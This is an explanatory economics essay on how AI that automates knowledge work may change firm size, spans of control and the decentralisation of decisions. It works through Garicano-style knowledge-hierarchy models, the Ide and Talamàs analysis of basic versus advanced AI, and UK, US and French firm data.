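# How automating knowledge work affects the size of firms and the decentralisation of decisions

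## What firm size and decentralised decision-making mean

Knowledge work depends mainly on what the worker knows. Examples include diagnosing a fault, assessing an insurance claim, drafting a contract and writing software. Automating it means having a machine do some of those tasks instead of a person. Most knowledge work happens inside firms, and much of a firm's structure, from its supervisors to its head office, exists to bring the right knowledge to the right problem. A technology that makes knowledge easier to obtain can therefore change how large firms become and who inside them makes the decisions. Economists have studied both effects for earlier information technology, and the answers depend heavily on what one means by "large" and by "who decides".

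For most of the history of computing, programmers could automate only what somebody could spell out as rules. *Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs) gives the example of a senior lawyer who has an instinct for complex cases but struggles to explain it. Such knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to write it down. Machine-learning systems make it possible to automate tacit work because they pick up patterns from data without anyone having to state the rules first. And while a lawyer's instinct stays with the lawyer, engineers can copy what one AI system has learned to any number of others.

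The effects of automation depend on whose tasks the machine takes over. In an insurance company's claims office, for example, clerks assess claims and a supervisor helps with the ones they cannot settle. If AI replaces the clerks, the office can attempt more cases, and the supervisor handles those the AI cannot settle. If AI replaces the supervisor, people still attempt the cases but pass the hard ones to a machine. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model this distinction formally, with AI as either a "co-worker" that does the task or a "co-pilot" that advises whoever is doing it. AI can also take over a task without eliminating the job. A supervisor also trains new clerks and calms angry customers, so software that answers the clerks' technical questions leaves the rest of the job in place.

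### Firm size

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Provides Resources, Data Tools, Website for Small Businesses* (2026) defines an establishment as a single physical location and a firm as one or more establishments under the same owner. An insurer with twelve offices is one firm with twelve establishments.

There are three common ways to measure that insurer's size. Employees are the people on its payroll. Sales, which British statistics call turnover and American ones receipts, are what customers pay it. Output is what the firm itself produces, which economists usually measure as value added, or sales minus the cost of the goods and services it buys from others. A shop that buys a television for £400 and sells it for £500 has sales of £500 and value added of about £100. So some trades look big by one measure and small by another. Among British businesses with fewer than 250 employees,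 wholesalers and retailers account for 14% of employment and 32% of turnover, while hotels, restaurants and similar businesses account for 9.2% of employment and 2.9% of turnover.

AI could make the measures of firm size differ much more. Chatterji and his co-authors mention that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and others have speculated that one person with AI systems might soon run a company worth a billion dollars. Such a company would have the smallest possible workforce but might have very large sales.

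The firm size distribution describes how many firms there are of each size, and in every rich country it is extremely lopsided. The shares below are for the UK at the start of 2025 and are calculated from counts in the Department for Business and Trade's *Business population estimates for the UK and regions 2025* (2025).

| Employees | Businesses | Share of businesses | Share of employment | Share of turnover |
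|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,272,535 | 75.1% | 16.6% | 7.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 1,150,875 | 20.2% | 14.8% | 12.7% |
| 10 to 49 | 220,085 | 3.9% | 15.4% | 14.0% |
| 50 to 249 | 38,435 | 0.7% | 13.3% | 17.2% |
| 250 or more | 8,335 | 0.15% | 40.0% | 48.8% |

(Employment includes working owners, and turnover leaves out financial firms.)

Three quarters of British businesses employ nobody but their owners. About one in 700 has 250 or more employees, and these businesses provide two fifths of private employment and nearly half of turnover. The United States looks similar, although its statisticians draw the line between small and large at 500 employees. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026) counts 36.2 million small businesses, 82.3% of them without employees, and 21,041 large ones. Small businesses there have 45.9% of private-sector employees but 35.0%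 of receipts, so their share of the economy depends on whether it is measured by employment or receipts.

The average is a poor guide to firm size when the distribution is this lopsided. Average employment per private business in Britain is 4.9 people, but the typical business is one person working alone, and the large ones average about 1,350 people each. The average can also change when the size of large firms doesn't. If a million people who had no work started one-person businesses and nothing else changed, average employment per business would fall from 4.9 to 4.4.

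Concentration is the share of an industry's or economy's sales or employment held by its largest firms. Economists often compute it for the top four or top ten firms in an industry, but the British band of firms with 250 or more employees can serve as a rough illustration. After the million new sole traders arrive, that band's share of employment falls only from 40% to about 39%. If the large firms instead doubled their turnover without hiring anyone, average employment would not change, but their share of turnover would rise from 49% to about 66%. Growth in sales that outpaces growth in employment is called scale without mass, and anyone who counted only employees would miss it. Concentration can even rise while the largest firms shrink, if the others shrink faster.

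Between 2010 and 2025, the number of British businesses without employees rose by 31% and the number of large businesses by 32%, while the number of small employers rose by only 15%. Ingham (2026), in *UK business population falls by 104,000 as self-employed numbers drop*, reports that the total number of businesses then fell to 5.6 million at the start of 2026, with 157,000 fewer unregistered self-employed people and 54,000 more employers. The fall in the total is within the margin of error (109,000 either way). The rise in employers is probably more reliable, because statisticians count employers from an official register but estimate the unregistered self-employed from a survey. The number of large businesses barely changed, rising from 8,335 to 8,355.

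Figures on one-person businesses need particular caution, because many people expect AI's effects to appear there first. The number of American businesses without employees nearly doubled between 1997 and 2022, from 15.4 million to 29.8 million, but most of that growth came before generative AI existed. Such a business also may not be its owner's main source of income, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025).

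### Span of control and layers

A firm's size depends on its span of control and its number of layers. The span of control is the number of workers, human or AI, that one manager or expert supports. Layers are the levels in the hierarchy, from the people who do the basic work up to the head of the firm.

Multiplying the spans at each level, meaning the number of people each manager supports, gives the number of workers at the bottom of the firm. If every manager supports eight people, a firm with four levels of managers above its workers can have 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 workers, and it needs 585 managers. If every manager supports sixteen, three levels are enough for the same 4,096 workers, and the number of managers drops to 273. Real firms have different spans at different levels, so *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) uses the geometric mean as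 the average. This works because spans multiply. A firm with a span of 4 at one level and 16 at the next has 64 workers at the bottom, the same as a firm with a span of 8 at both.

A wider span does not by itself make a firm larger or smaller. The firm with a span of sixteen could drop a level of managers and keep its 4,096 workers, or keep all four levels and grow to 65,536 workers. The outcome depends on whether the firm can sell what the extra workers would produce, and on what else limits its growth.

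AI also makes it necessary to specify whether a manager's span of control includes AI agents. A manager in charge of five people and forty agents has a span of 45 if the agents count and 5 if they don't. If they count, replacing ten people with forty agents widens the span even though the firm has fewer employees.

### Three senses of decentralisation

Decentralisation is the degree to which people below the top of a firm make its decisions. The word covers three separate things, and the claims office shows how they differ.

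Problem-solving is decentralised when the person who first meets a problem solves it without help. For example, a clerk receives a claim for water damage, reads the policy, looks at the photographs and works out for herself that the insurer should pay £3,000.

An employee who solves a case may still only be able to recommend a payment. If the rules require a supervisor's signature on every payment above £1,000, she cannot approve a larger one herself. Raising her limit to £5,000 decentralises authority, because she can then commit the company's money up to that amount. She may still consult colleagues before she signs.

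Finally, the clerk might leave and set up her own claims-handling business, with the insurer as a client. She then owns the computers and the customer list, keeps the profit, and can turn work away. This is decentralisation of ownership. It is prominent in economics because of the property rights theory of the firm, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed in the 1980s and 1990s. In that theory, ownership matters because no contract covers every eventuality, and the owner of an asset gets to decide whatever the contract leaves open.

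Any of these can change without the others. An owner whose contract requires the insurer's approval for every payment has less authority over a claim than a trusted employee has. If the insurer gives its clerks an AI adviser and they can then settle most hard cases without the supervisor, problem-solving has moved down. But if the same software lets head office watch every file as it progresses, and management responds by cutting the clerks' approval limit to £500, authority has moved up. Whether AI has "decentralised" this office depends on whether the word refers to problem-solving or authority.

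Decentralisation is also harder to judge when AI does a clerk's entire job. If software settles a claim without a supervisor seeing it, the problem is solved at the bottom of the hierarchy, but no clerk has gained any say over the decision. The managers who set the software's rules may have gained a good deal.

### Why firms have limits

Hierarchies can grow by adding people and layers, but a single firm does not do everything, partly because managers and experts have limited time. If each clerk brings the supervisor five questions a day and each question takes twelve minutes, each clerk uses an hour of the supervisor's time, so a supervisor with an eight-hour day can support at most eight clerks. Firms save this time by sending upward only the cases that people below cannot handle, a practice known as management by exception. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his own job that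 way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." Luis Garicano introduced a formal economic model of this arrangement, the knowledge hierarchy, in 2000.

The firm could hire more supervisors, but then someone has to manage them, and each new layer puts more distance between the top and the work. Another limit is that useful knowledge is scattered among many people and much of it concerns particular places and moments, a point Friedrich Hayek made famous in 1945. The clerk in a flooded town knows which local builders pad their invoices, and head office does not. She can report it, but some detail is lost at every step. *The Headless Firm* (2026) expresses this loss in an old way, as a control transmission factor below one that applies again at each layer. If 90% of a message survives each handover, 81% survives two and about 66% survives four. At some point, the control lost by adding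 a layer outweighs the capacity gained.

A firm can also buy a task from someone else instead of organising it itself. The insurer can employ its own loss adjusters, the specialists who inspect damage, or pay an outside company for each visit. If it employs them, it has to supervise them and faces the problems just described. If it buys from outside, it has to find a supplier, write a contract, and risk the supplier exploiting whatever the contract leaves out. Transaction cost economics, a field that owes much to Oliver Williamson, explains a firm's boundary by comparing these costs. The choice also affects measures of firm size. When the insurer outsources its adjusters, its number of employees and value added fall, but its sales may not change.

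AI could plausibly loosen every one of these limits, both those that keep firms small and those that keep work inside them. Its overall effect therefore can't be inferred from the technology alone, and each mechanism has to be considered separately. When experts share their knowledge, AI can change how much of a solver's time each request for help takes. Autonomous AI can carry out tasks as well as advise, so it can replace either the worker or the solver. Non-autonomous AI can only advise a person who does the task, and other systems coordinate people's work. Workers can find out more for themselves when information is easier to get, and can ask others more readily when communication is easier. Codification, which means turning what a person knows into data or a model that others can hold and use, changes where in the firm that knowledge is available. Computing alters both the cost of dealing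 with outside suppliers and the advantage of spreading one software investment over more sales.

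## How sharing knowledge limits the size of a firm

Experts' time limits the size of a firm that depends on their help. Luis Garicano based a theory of hierarchy on this limit in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). In his model, work produces common and rare problems, and learning to solve any of them takes effort. If everybody learned everything, most people would hardly ever use what they knew about the rare problems. It is more efficient for most people to learn to solve the common problems and pass the others to a few specialists, who see enough rare problems to make the learning worthwhile. In such a knowledge hierarchy, workers attempt every task first, and the specialists, or solvers, help with the problems workers can't solve.

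The arrangement makes sense only if the knowledge is tacit. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* explains that it is then hard to match a problem in advance to someone who can solve it, and that experts can't lay out a plan of action beforehand. If a claims office could tell how hard a claim was before anyone worked on it, it would send the hard ones straight to the supervisor. Clerks would also stop asking the supervisor for help if she could write down everything she knew for them to read. Since neither is possible in practice, clerks try each claim first and ask her about the ones they can't solve.

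The people in Garicano's model start out identical and differ only in what they choose to learn. In *Inequality and the Organization of Knowledge* (2004), Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg let people differ in ability. They objected that research on wage inequality had taken the organisation of production as fixed, putting high-skill and low-skill labour into a formula that ignored who worked with whom. In their fuller theory, *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy* (2006), people of different skill match with one another in hierarchies. The less skilled then learn and earn relatively less than they would if everyone worked alone.

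In the simpler version below, each person's knowledge is fixed and visible to everyone, and a firm has at most two layers. Later work adds AI to this economy.

### The span formula

Each person has a level of knowledge, z, between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems that person can solve alone. A worker spends one unit of time on one task, and each task contains one problem. The firm gets one unit of output if somebody in the firm solves the problem, and nothing otherwise.

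A worker who gets stuck asks the solver, and each request uses up a share h of the solver's time, the helping cost. The solver loses that time whether or not she turns out to know the answer. Because a worker gets stuck on a share 1 − z of tasks, one worker takes up h(1 − z) of the solver's time on average, and n workers take up n times as much. The firm hires workers until the solver has no time left, which happens when n × h × (1 − z) = 1. Rearranging gives the span of control:

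n(z) = 1 / (h(1 − z))

The claims office described earlier, where twelve-minute questions limited the supervisor to eight clerks, fits this formula. If a clerk handles 25 claims in an eight-hour day, each claim takes 19.2 minutes. A twelve-minute question takes 62.5% of that time, so h is 0.625. The clerk settles 20 of the 25 claims alone, so z is 0.8. The formula then gives 1/(0.625 × 0.2) = 8 clerks.

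That span would double if the supervisor learned to answer each question in six minutes, or if the clerks learned to settle 90% of claims instead of 80%. The second change would halve the number of questions, from 20% of claims to 10%. Small improvements in workers' knowledge matter more as workers get closer to rarely needing help.

Only the second change decentralises anything. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* treats the span of control as a measure of decentralisation because a solver can support more workers only if those workers solve more on their own. That is true as long as h, the cost of helping, stays the same. If answers only get quicker, the supervisor can support sixteen clerks instead of eight, but each clerk depends on her as much as before. A wider span in real data is therefore weak evidence of decentralisation unless one also knows how the cost of helping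 changed. Even with h fixed, the measure covers only problem-solving. The model has no approval limits or required signatures, so it can't show where authority lies.

### Who becomes a solver and who works for whom

In this model the most knowledgeable people always become solvers, because a solver can use her knowledge on many problems, while a worker can use it on only one. Suppose h is one half and a solver who can solve 95% of problems helps four workers who can each solve half. She knows everything her workers know, so the team completes 95% of its four tasks and produces 3.8 units. If she learned to solve the remaining 5%, output would rise by 0.2 units.

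Suppose instead that one of her workers learns an extra 5%. The team could already solve those problems, so the only gain is that the solver gets fewer questions. She saves 0.025 of her time, enough to support a tenth of another worker. That tenth of a worker produces 0.095 units but costs at least 0.05 in wages, since a person who solves half of all problems could earn 0.5 by working alone. The firm is left with at most 0.045, less than a quarter of what it gains when the solver learns the same thing.

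Better workers also join better solvers. Suppose one group of workers can solve nothing alone and another can solve half of all problems. With h at one half, a solver can support two workers from the first group or four from the second. One solver can solve 80% of problems and another can solve all of them. If the better solver takes the better workers, the two teams produce 4 × 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 5.6 units. If she takes the weaker workers, the teams produce 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.2. A solver can support more of the better workers, and her extra knowledge raises the output of each one. Firms competing to hire people therefore end up with the first arrangement.

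Firms with the best workers have the widest spans of control and the best solvers, so the most decentralised firms, where workers solve the most problems without help, are also the largest by employees and output.

### A worked example

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* illustrates the economy before AI with an example in which h is one half and knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across 100 million people. Everyone with knowledge below a dividing line, d, is a worker, and everyone above it is a solver. The line must fall where the time needed to help workers equals the time solvers have.

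Workers make up a share d of the population. Their knowledge runs evenly from 0 to d, so on average they solve d/2 of their problems and get stuck on 1 − d/2. Each request takes half a unit of time, so together they need ½ × d × (1 − d/2) units of help for each person in the population. Solvers are the remaining 1 − d, with one unit of time each. Setting the two equal gives

½ × d × (1 − d/2) = 1 − d

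which simplifies to d² − 6d + 4 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is 3 − √5, or about 0.764. So 76.4 million people are workers and 23.6 million are solvers, and because each firm has one solver, there are 23.6 million firms.

The same reasoning shows who works for whom. Workers with knowledge between 0 and z need ½(z − z²/2) units of help in total. The solvers just above the dividing line d provide it, so workers at level z have a solver with knowledge d + ½(z − z²/2). A firm completes every task whose problem its solver could handle, so its output is its span multiplied by its solver's knowledge.

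| Firm | Workers' knowledge | Solver's knowledge | Span of control | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0 | 0.764 | 2 | 1.53 |
| Median | 0.273 | 0.882 | 2.75 | 2.43 |
| Largest | 0.764 | 1 | 8.47 | 8.47 |

(Fractions of a worker can be read as part-time employees.)

In the smallest firms, workers solve no problems and ask the solver about every task. In the largest, workers solve 76% of problems alone and pass on the rest. Across the economy, workers solve about 29 million problems without help, solvers solve another 40 million, and about 7 million go unsolved. Total output is 69 million units. If all 100 million people worked alone, they would produce 50 million, so sharing what they already know raises output by 38%.

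Everybody also earns more than they would alone, so nobody leaves. A person who knows nothing would produce nothing alone but earns 0.36 as a worker, because even they can make routine attempts that would otherwise take up a solver's time. The most knowledgeable person earns 1.58, compared with 1 alone.

Some people work alone when helping others takes enough of a solver's time. With knowledge spread evenly, this happens once h exceeds three quarters. In the paper's other illustration, h is 0.8125. Under the same conditions, people with knowledge below 0.56 are workers and those above 0.67 are solvers. The 12% in between run one-person firms. They know too much for a firm to gain from giving them a solver and too little to be worth consulting. Each solver also helps fewer workers, between 1.2 and 2.8. When help takes more time, firms are therefore more numerous and smaller in both employees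 and output.

The example poorly matches the actual distribution of firm sizes. The most productive tenth of its firms account for about 22% of output, whereas a far smaller fraction of British businesses has nearly half of all turnover. A two-layer model with one solver per firm is unlikely to produce firms as large as a bank or a supermarket chain, whatever numbers are chosen.

### Adding layers

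Garicano's original model allowed any number of layers, and adding layers lets one expert support more clerks. Suppose the claims clerks can settle 80% of claims, their supervisors 95%, and a specialist above the supervisors 99%. The specialist sees only the 5% of claims that neither the clerks nor the supervisors can settle. If each question still takes twelve minutes, one specialist can support 1/(0.625 × 0.05) = 32 clerks and the four supervisors who help them. A chief expert who knows everything would see only the last 1%, and could support 160 clerks, 20 supervisors and 5 specialists.

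The numbers form a pyramid because each layer handles only what the layers below can't. Besides the experts' time, the number of claims also limits the firm's size. The office needs to receive 4,000 claims a day to give the chief expert the 40 that nobody else can settle. An insurer with half as many claims would pay for an expert who was idle half the time. It could instead leave the hardest 1% unsettled, or hire an outside expert part-time. The depth of the hierarchy therefore depends on how much work the firm can get, and firms in small markets will have fewer layers and less specialised people at the top.

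Adding a layer can also move problem-solving upward. In Garicano's model, people choose how much to learn, and a worker who can ask someone more knowledgeable has less reason to learn to solve rarer problems. A growing firm may add a solver at the top and employ less knowledgeable people below. It then has more employees and produces more, but its workers solve a smaller share of problems alone. This is the opposite of the two-layer example, where workers in larger firms solve a larger share alone.

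### Evidence from law firms and French manufacturers

Law is a good place to test the theory because associates do much of the work and take difficult questions to partners. Garicano and Thomas Hubbard tested it in *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge*, using confidential data on thousands of law offices from the 1992 US Census of Services. In their model, as in the claims office, expertise is worthwhile only when there is enough work to keep using it. They found that as markets grow and lawyers specialise by field, a larger share of lawyers work in hierarchies and each partner has more associates. One would expect this if the volume of work limits how much a firm can use its experts.

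In a companion study, Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimated how much the arrangement is worth. They examined the earnings of US lawyers, how their offices were organised and who worked with whom, and found these patterns generally consistent with the model's main predictions. They then fitted the 2006 model to the data and calculated that hierarchy raises the industry's production by at least 30%, compared with lawyers in the same office not dividing work by difficulty. (The 38% in the worked example rests on an arbitrary choice of h, so the closeness of the two figures means little.)

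The 30% estimate is somewhat uncertain because it depends on the model's prediction of what lawyers would produce without hierarchies, and nobody has observed a legal industry without them. The patterns in who works with whom are better evidence for the theory, though other theories could explain some of them. For example, partners might attract able associates because of their reputation or clients rather than their skill at answering questions.

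The best-known evidence on layers comes from France. In *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies*, Lorenzo Caliendo, Ferdinando Monte and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg (2015) studied manufacturing firms between 2002 and 2007. They used occupational codes to sort each firm's employees into up to four layers: owners and chief executives, senior staff, supervisors, and clerks and production workers. The typical firm was a pyramid, in which each layer worked fewer total hours and earned higher pay than the one below. Firms with higher value added were more likely to add a layer and less likely to drop one.

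Their most telling result is that French firms that expanded a lot tended to add layers, and average pay then fell in the layers they already had. Firms that expanded a little without adding a layer raised average pay in every layer. This fits a knowledge hierarchy well if pay reflects knowledge. A firm that adds a layer can manage with less knowledgeable people below it, while in a firm that keeps its layers, each manager can supervise more people only if those people need less help. The fall in pay would be hard to explain if growing firms simply shared their success with their staff.

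If that reading is correct, French firms that grew by adding layers centralised problem-solving, and those that grew without adding layers decentralised it. But the researchers saw pay and job titles, not who asked whom for help. Average pay in a layer can also fall because a growing firm hires many young people at starting salaries. Those recruits probably do know less, as the theory says, but the firm may have hired them for reasons unrelated to the new layer. The French results are good evidence that layers matter for how firms grow, but weaker evidence that the need for help is the reason.

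### What the model leaves out

In the model, workers try their best and ask only when they are stuck. Real clerks might pass on a tedious claim they could have settled, or settle one badly to avoid looking ignorant. If clerks pass on tedious claims and so settle 70% instead of the 80% they are capable of, the supervisor's span in the formula falls from eight to 5.3. Incentives therefore affect how large a team can be, partly by changing the share of problems that reach the solver.

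The more checking a job requires, the less a gain in workers' knowledge widens a manager's span. The basic formula leaves out the time managers spend checking that people work, which Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz included in their models of hierarchies in the 1970s. Suppose the claims supervisor spends 24 minutes a day checking each clerk, in addition to answering questions. Her span falls from 8 to 5.7. If the clerks then learn to settle 90% of claims, it rises only to 8.9, compared with 16 without monitoring. Even if the clerks never asked anything, she could supervise no more than 20. The basic formula's least trustworthy prediction is that spans grow without limit as workers approach complete knowledge.

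Firms in the model also have no market power. Each firm can sell all it produces at the same price and buys nothing from other firms, so its output, sales and value added are the same number. In reality, a firm that expands may have to cut its prices. In a later study of Portuguese firms, Caliendo, Rossi-Hansberg and two other co-authors (2020) found that when a firm added a layer of management in response to a change in demand or productivity, it produced more with the same resources but earned less revenue from them, because its prices fell. Size measured by output and size measured by sales can therefore change by different amounts, and the model can't be used to estimate the difference.

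Fixed costs matter most for firm size. Firms in the model have none, so two solvers gain nothing by sharing a building, a brand or a computer system, and each solver's team counts as a separate firm. A law firm with fifty partners, each with their own associates, would therefore count as fifty firms. The 23.6 million "firms" in the worked example are really teams, and the model does not determine how many of them belong to one company. Its predictions about spans and about how much workers solve alone are affected fairly little, because they concern what happens inside a team. Its predictions about firm size need more care, because even if a technology makes teams smaller, companies could still grow in employees, sales and output by having more teams.

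## What happens when AI can both do the work and solve the exceptions

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* adds autonomous AI, which can both carry out tasks and advise others, to the economy of workers and solvers that so far has contained only people. Firms rent compute, the computing power that runs AI, and each unit becomes one AI agent that does as much in a day as one person. Agents can do whatever people can, and they all have the same knowledge. Adding a very large number of them therefore differs from immigration or offshoring, which add people who vary in how much they know.

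The effect of AI on firm size, measured by output, depends on whether the AI's knowledge is above or below the level that separated workers from solvers before it arrived. In the earlier worked example of 100 million people, with h at one half, that level was 0.764. Basic AI, which falls below it, moves people from routine work into solving, and the largest and smallest firms both produce less. Advanced AI, which falls above it, moves people from solving into routine work, and both produce more. AI agents count towards a solver's span of control just as people do.

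### Five kinds of firm

Before AI, a person could work alone or help a team of human workers. AI makes three more arrangements possible: an AI agent can work alone, a person can direct AI agents and help with the problems they can't solve, or an AI agent can help human workers. No firm uses AI both to do the work and to help with the exceptions, because an AI helper would know only what the AI workers already know and couldn't solve the problems they can't.

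The model assumes that there are more tasks than people and AI together could attempt, and more compute than people can work with. Some AI agents therefore work alone, and their output sets the price of all AI. An agent with knowledge 0.425 produces 0.425 units alone, so its owner can charge 0.425 units to any firm that wants to use it differently.

The AI agents left working alone also determine who becomes a worker and who becomes a solver. If a person who knew less than the AI were a solver, one of these agents could swap places with her and output would rise, because a solver applies her knowledge to several workers' problems. So no one who knows less than the AI is a solver. No one who knows more than the AI is a worker either, because help is most useful to those who would fail most often without it. AI is therefore the most knowledgeable worker and the least knowledgeable solver. Since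 more knowledgeable workers are matched with more knowledgeable solvers, the most knowledgeable people help AI workers, and AI solvers help the least knowledgeable people.

The table gives the number of firms of each kind, in millions, for the paper's two illustrative levels of AI. The paper reports the totals, and the other figures follow from its equations.

| Kind of firm | Before AI | AI at 0.425 | AI at 0.85 |
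|---|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 0 | 10.8 | 0 |
| A person helping human workers | 23.6 | 16.7 | 10.2 |
| A person directing AI workers | – | 30.0 | 4.8 |
| AI helping human workers | – | 0 | 14.3 |
| Total with two layers | 23.6 | 46.7 | 29.3 |

(The table leaves out AI agents that work alone, because their number depends on how much compute exists.)

Many firms use no AI, even though every firm has access to it. Renting an AI agent costs as much as the agent could earn working alone, and for some teams that is more than the agent would add.

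### Basic AI moves people into solving

An AI at 0.425 can solve 42.5% of problems, fewer than many former workers can. It still makes routine work cheaper, so more people find it worthwhile to lead a team. Demand for solvers rises, and the best of the former workers become solvers.

Two knowledge levels, a and b, determine the sizes of firms. The least knowledgeable solver has knowledge a, and solvers above b direct AI instead of helping people. Everyone below 0.425 is still a worker. Together these workers need ½ × (0.425 − 0.425²/2) = 0.167 units of help per person in the population. The solvers between a and b provide this help, so b = a + 0.167.

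A solver at b must earn the same whether she helps people or directs AI, because otherwise everyone near her would choose the better-paid option. If she directs AI, her span is 1/(0.5 × 0.575) = 3.48 agents. She gets a share b of their tasks done and pays 0.425 for each agent, so she earns 3.48 × (b − 0.425).

If she helps people, her pay builds up from the bottom. The solver at a earns only a, because people just below her work alone and earn what they produce. Above a, pay rises with knowledge at a rate equal to the span, since a solver who can answer one more kind of question can answer it for her whole team. Wide spans also mean that fewer solvers are needed for each level of worker, and the two effects cancel out. The total rise from a to b is therefore the same as the range of knowledge among the workers, 0.425. Setting the two incomes equal gives

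3.48 × (b − 0.425) = a + 0.425

Together with b = a + 0.167, this gives a = 0.533 and b = 0.700. Everyone above 0.533 leads a firm, so there are 46.7 million two-layer firms, almost twice as many as before.

With AI, the largest firm belongs to a person who knows everything and directs 3.48 agents. It produces 3.48 units, compared with 8.47 for the largest firm before AI. The smallest firm has two workers who know nothing and a solver able to handle 53.3% of problems, so it produces 2 × 0.533 = 1.07 units, down from 1.53. The largest firms before AI relied on workers who could solve 76% of problems and seldom needed help, but those people now lead their own firms.

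Of the 76.4 million former workers, 42.5 million are still workers, 10.8 million work alone and 23.1 million have become solvers. Every former solver now directs AI, so the remaining workers all get their help from former workers. In a claims office, the supervisor would run AI agents while the best former clerks answered the other clerks' questions. The clerks they helped would settle fewer hard claims than before, even if they never used the AI themselves.

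The paper cites some anecdotal support for this. Beane and Anthony (2024) found that junior analysts in investment banks had become more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks the juniors used to do. In a 2022 survey of more than 200 lawyers who work on mergers, most agreed that automating routine work let junior lawyers concentrate on harder matters. Both findings fit the model, but neither source measured firm size. Litera, which ran the survey, also sells legal technology, and it collected lawyers' opinions about their work rather than records of who did what.

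The paper proves that the largest and smallest firms shrink, but not that firms in general do. In the example, average output per two-layer firm falls from 2.93 to 2.47 units, but the median rises from 2.43 to 2.67. Many solvers in the middle who used to help two or three people now direct 3.48 agents. About 71% of the people who were already solvers get a wider span of control, and only those who had the best human workers get a narrower one.

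### Advanced AI moves people into routine work

An AI at 0.85 knows more than the 8.6 million human solvers between 0.764 and 0.85. They can no longer compete with it at answering questions, so they become workers. This leaves 85 million human workers and 15 million human solvers.

AI also takes on the least knowledgeable workers, up to some level c. People between 0.85 and b help the remaining workers, and people above b direct AI. As before, the time that workers need must equal the time that solvers have:

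b = 0.85 + ½ × [(0.85 − 0.85²/2) − (c − c²/2)]

The solver at b must again earn the same in either role. Her span with AI is 1/(0.5 × 0.15) = 13.33. The least knowledgeable human solver earns 0.85, the same as the AI she could be swapped for, and solvers' pay rises from there by the range of knowledge among the workers they help, 0.85 − c. So

13.33 × (b − 0.85) = 0.85 + (0.85 − c)

Combining the two equations gives c² − 1.7c + 0.4675 = 0, so c = 0.345 and b = 0.952. The 34.5 million workers below 0.345 need 14.3 million AI solvers. With the 15 million human solvers, there are 29.3 million two-layer firms.

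In the largest firm, one person who knows everything directs 13.33 AI agents, and output is 13.33 units. In the smallest, an AI helps two workers who know nothing, and output is 2 × 0.85 = 1.7 units. Average output per firm rises from 2.93 to 4.72 units, but the median rises only from 2.43 to 2.65 because most of the growth comes from a minority of firms.

Everyone who remains a solver helps more workers than before, because those workers know more than the ones they used to help. The 19 million least knowledgeable workers get a better solver than they had before, but the other 57 million who remain workers get a worse one, because the best people now direct AI. The most knowledgeable people earn more with both of these AIs, while the least knowledgeable earn more only with the advanced one.

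In this example, the largest firm's output is always 2/(1 − z), where z is the AI's knowledge. The firm produces 5 units when z is 0.6, 8.47 units (the same as before AI) when z is 0.764, and 40 units when z is 0.95. If AI kept improving and firms adjusted fully each time, the largest firm would at first be smaller than before AI and later become larger. Evidence that AI had made the largest firms smaller would therefore be a poor guide to what better AI would do.

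The same AI can be basic in one economy and advanced in another. If h were a quarter instead of a half, good solvers could help more people and the dividing line before AI would be 0.877, so an AI at 0.85 would be basic. It would cut the largest firm's output from 32.5 units to 26.7. With h at a half, the same AI is advanced and raises that output from 8.47 to 13.33. The paper suggests that an AI could be basic in a rich country, which has better communications and a more knowledgeable population, and advanced in a poorer one.

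These firm-size results come from the December 2024 version of *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. When the *Journal of Political Economy* published the paper a year later, the abstract covered total output and who gains from AI but not firm size. In a May 2025 manuscript that names the journal's editor, Ide and Talamàs keep the movement of people between roles in the main text and refer readers to an online appendix for firm size, productivity and decentralisation. They therefore seem to have moved the results rather than withdrawn them. The results also follow quite directly from what remains in the main text. Given the knowledge of the best worker in the economy (0.425 or 0.85), the span formula gives the output of the largest firm.

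### Firms with one person

With both basic and advanced AI, the firms with the highest output each employ one person, because the best workers join the best solvers and AI is the best available worker. With basic AI, these firms are the largest in the economy but still smaller than the largest firms before AI. Only advanced AI makes them larger. The paper calls them superstar firms with "scale without mass".

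The paper proves that such superstars appear once AI passes some threshold above the old dividing line. With the example's numbers, any advanced AI passes it. The firms also become very large as AI approaches complete knowledge. A person could direct 200 agents with knowledge 0.99, or 2,000 with knowledge 0.999, because so few of the agents' problems would need the person's attention.

This result assumes that AI flags every problem it cannot solve and never needs checking. Without those assumptions, the firm looks less like the one-person billion-dollar company that some technology executives expect. If checking each agent took 5% of the person's time, as it did for the claims supervisor and her clerks, a person using AI that solves 85% of problems could direct 8 agents instead of 13.3, and the firm would produce less than the largest firm did before AI. With AI that solves 99% of problems,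 the person could direct 18 agents instead of 200. The size of one-person firms may therefore depend more on how much checking AI needs than on how many problems it can solve.

If AI could solve every problem, no person could add anything to its work, so nobody would have a reason to put a human solver above a team of AI agents. The most knowledgeable people, who gain from any less capable AI, would then lose.

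### Counting only people

Firm size measured from payroll data would differ from firm size measured by output, because payrolls leave out AI agents. The next table compares a firm's output with the number of people in it, including the solver if she is human.

| Two-layer firms | Before AI | AI at 0.425 | AI at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest output | 1.53 | 1.07 | 1.70 |
| Median output | 2.43 | 2.67 | 2.65 |
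| Average output | 2.93 | 2.47 | 4.72 |
| Largest output | 8.47 | 3.48 | 13.33 |
| Fewest people | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Average people | 4.2 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Most people | 9.5 | 4.5 | 14.3 |

With basic AI, the average firm's output falls, and its number of people falls much more. With advanced AI, average output rises by 61% while the average number of people falls by 19%. Someone studying advanced AI's effect on firm size would therefore reach opposite conclusions from employment records and production records.

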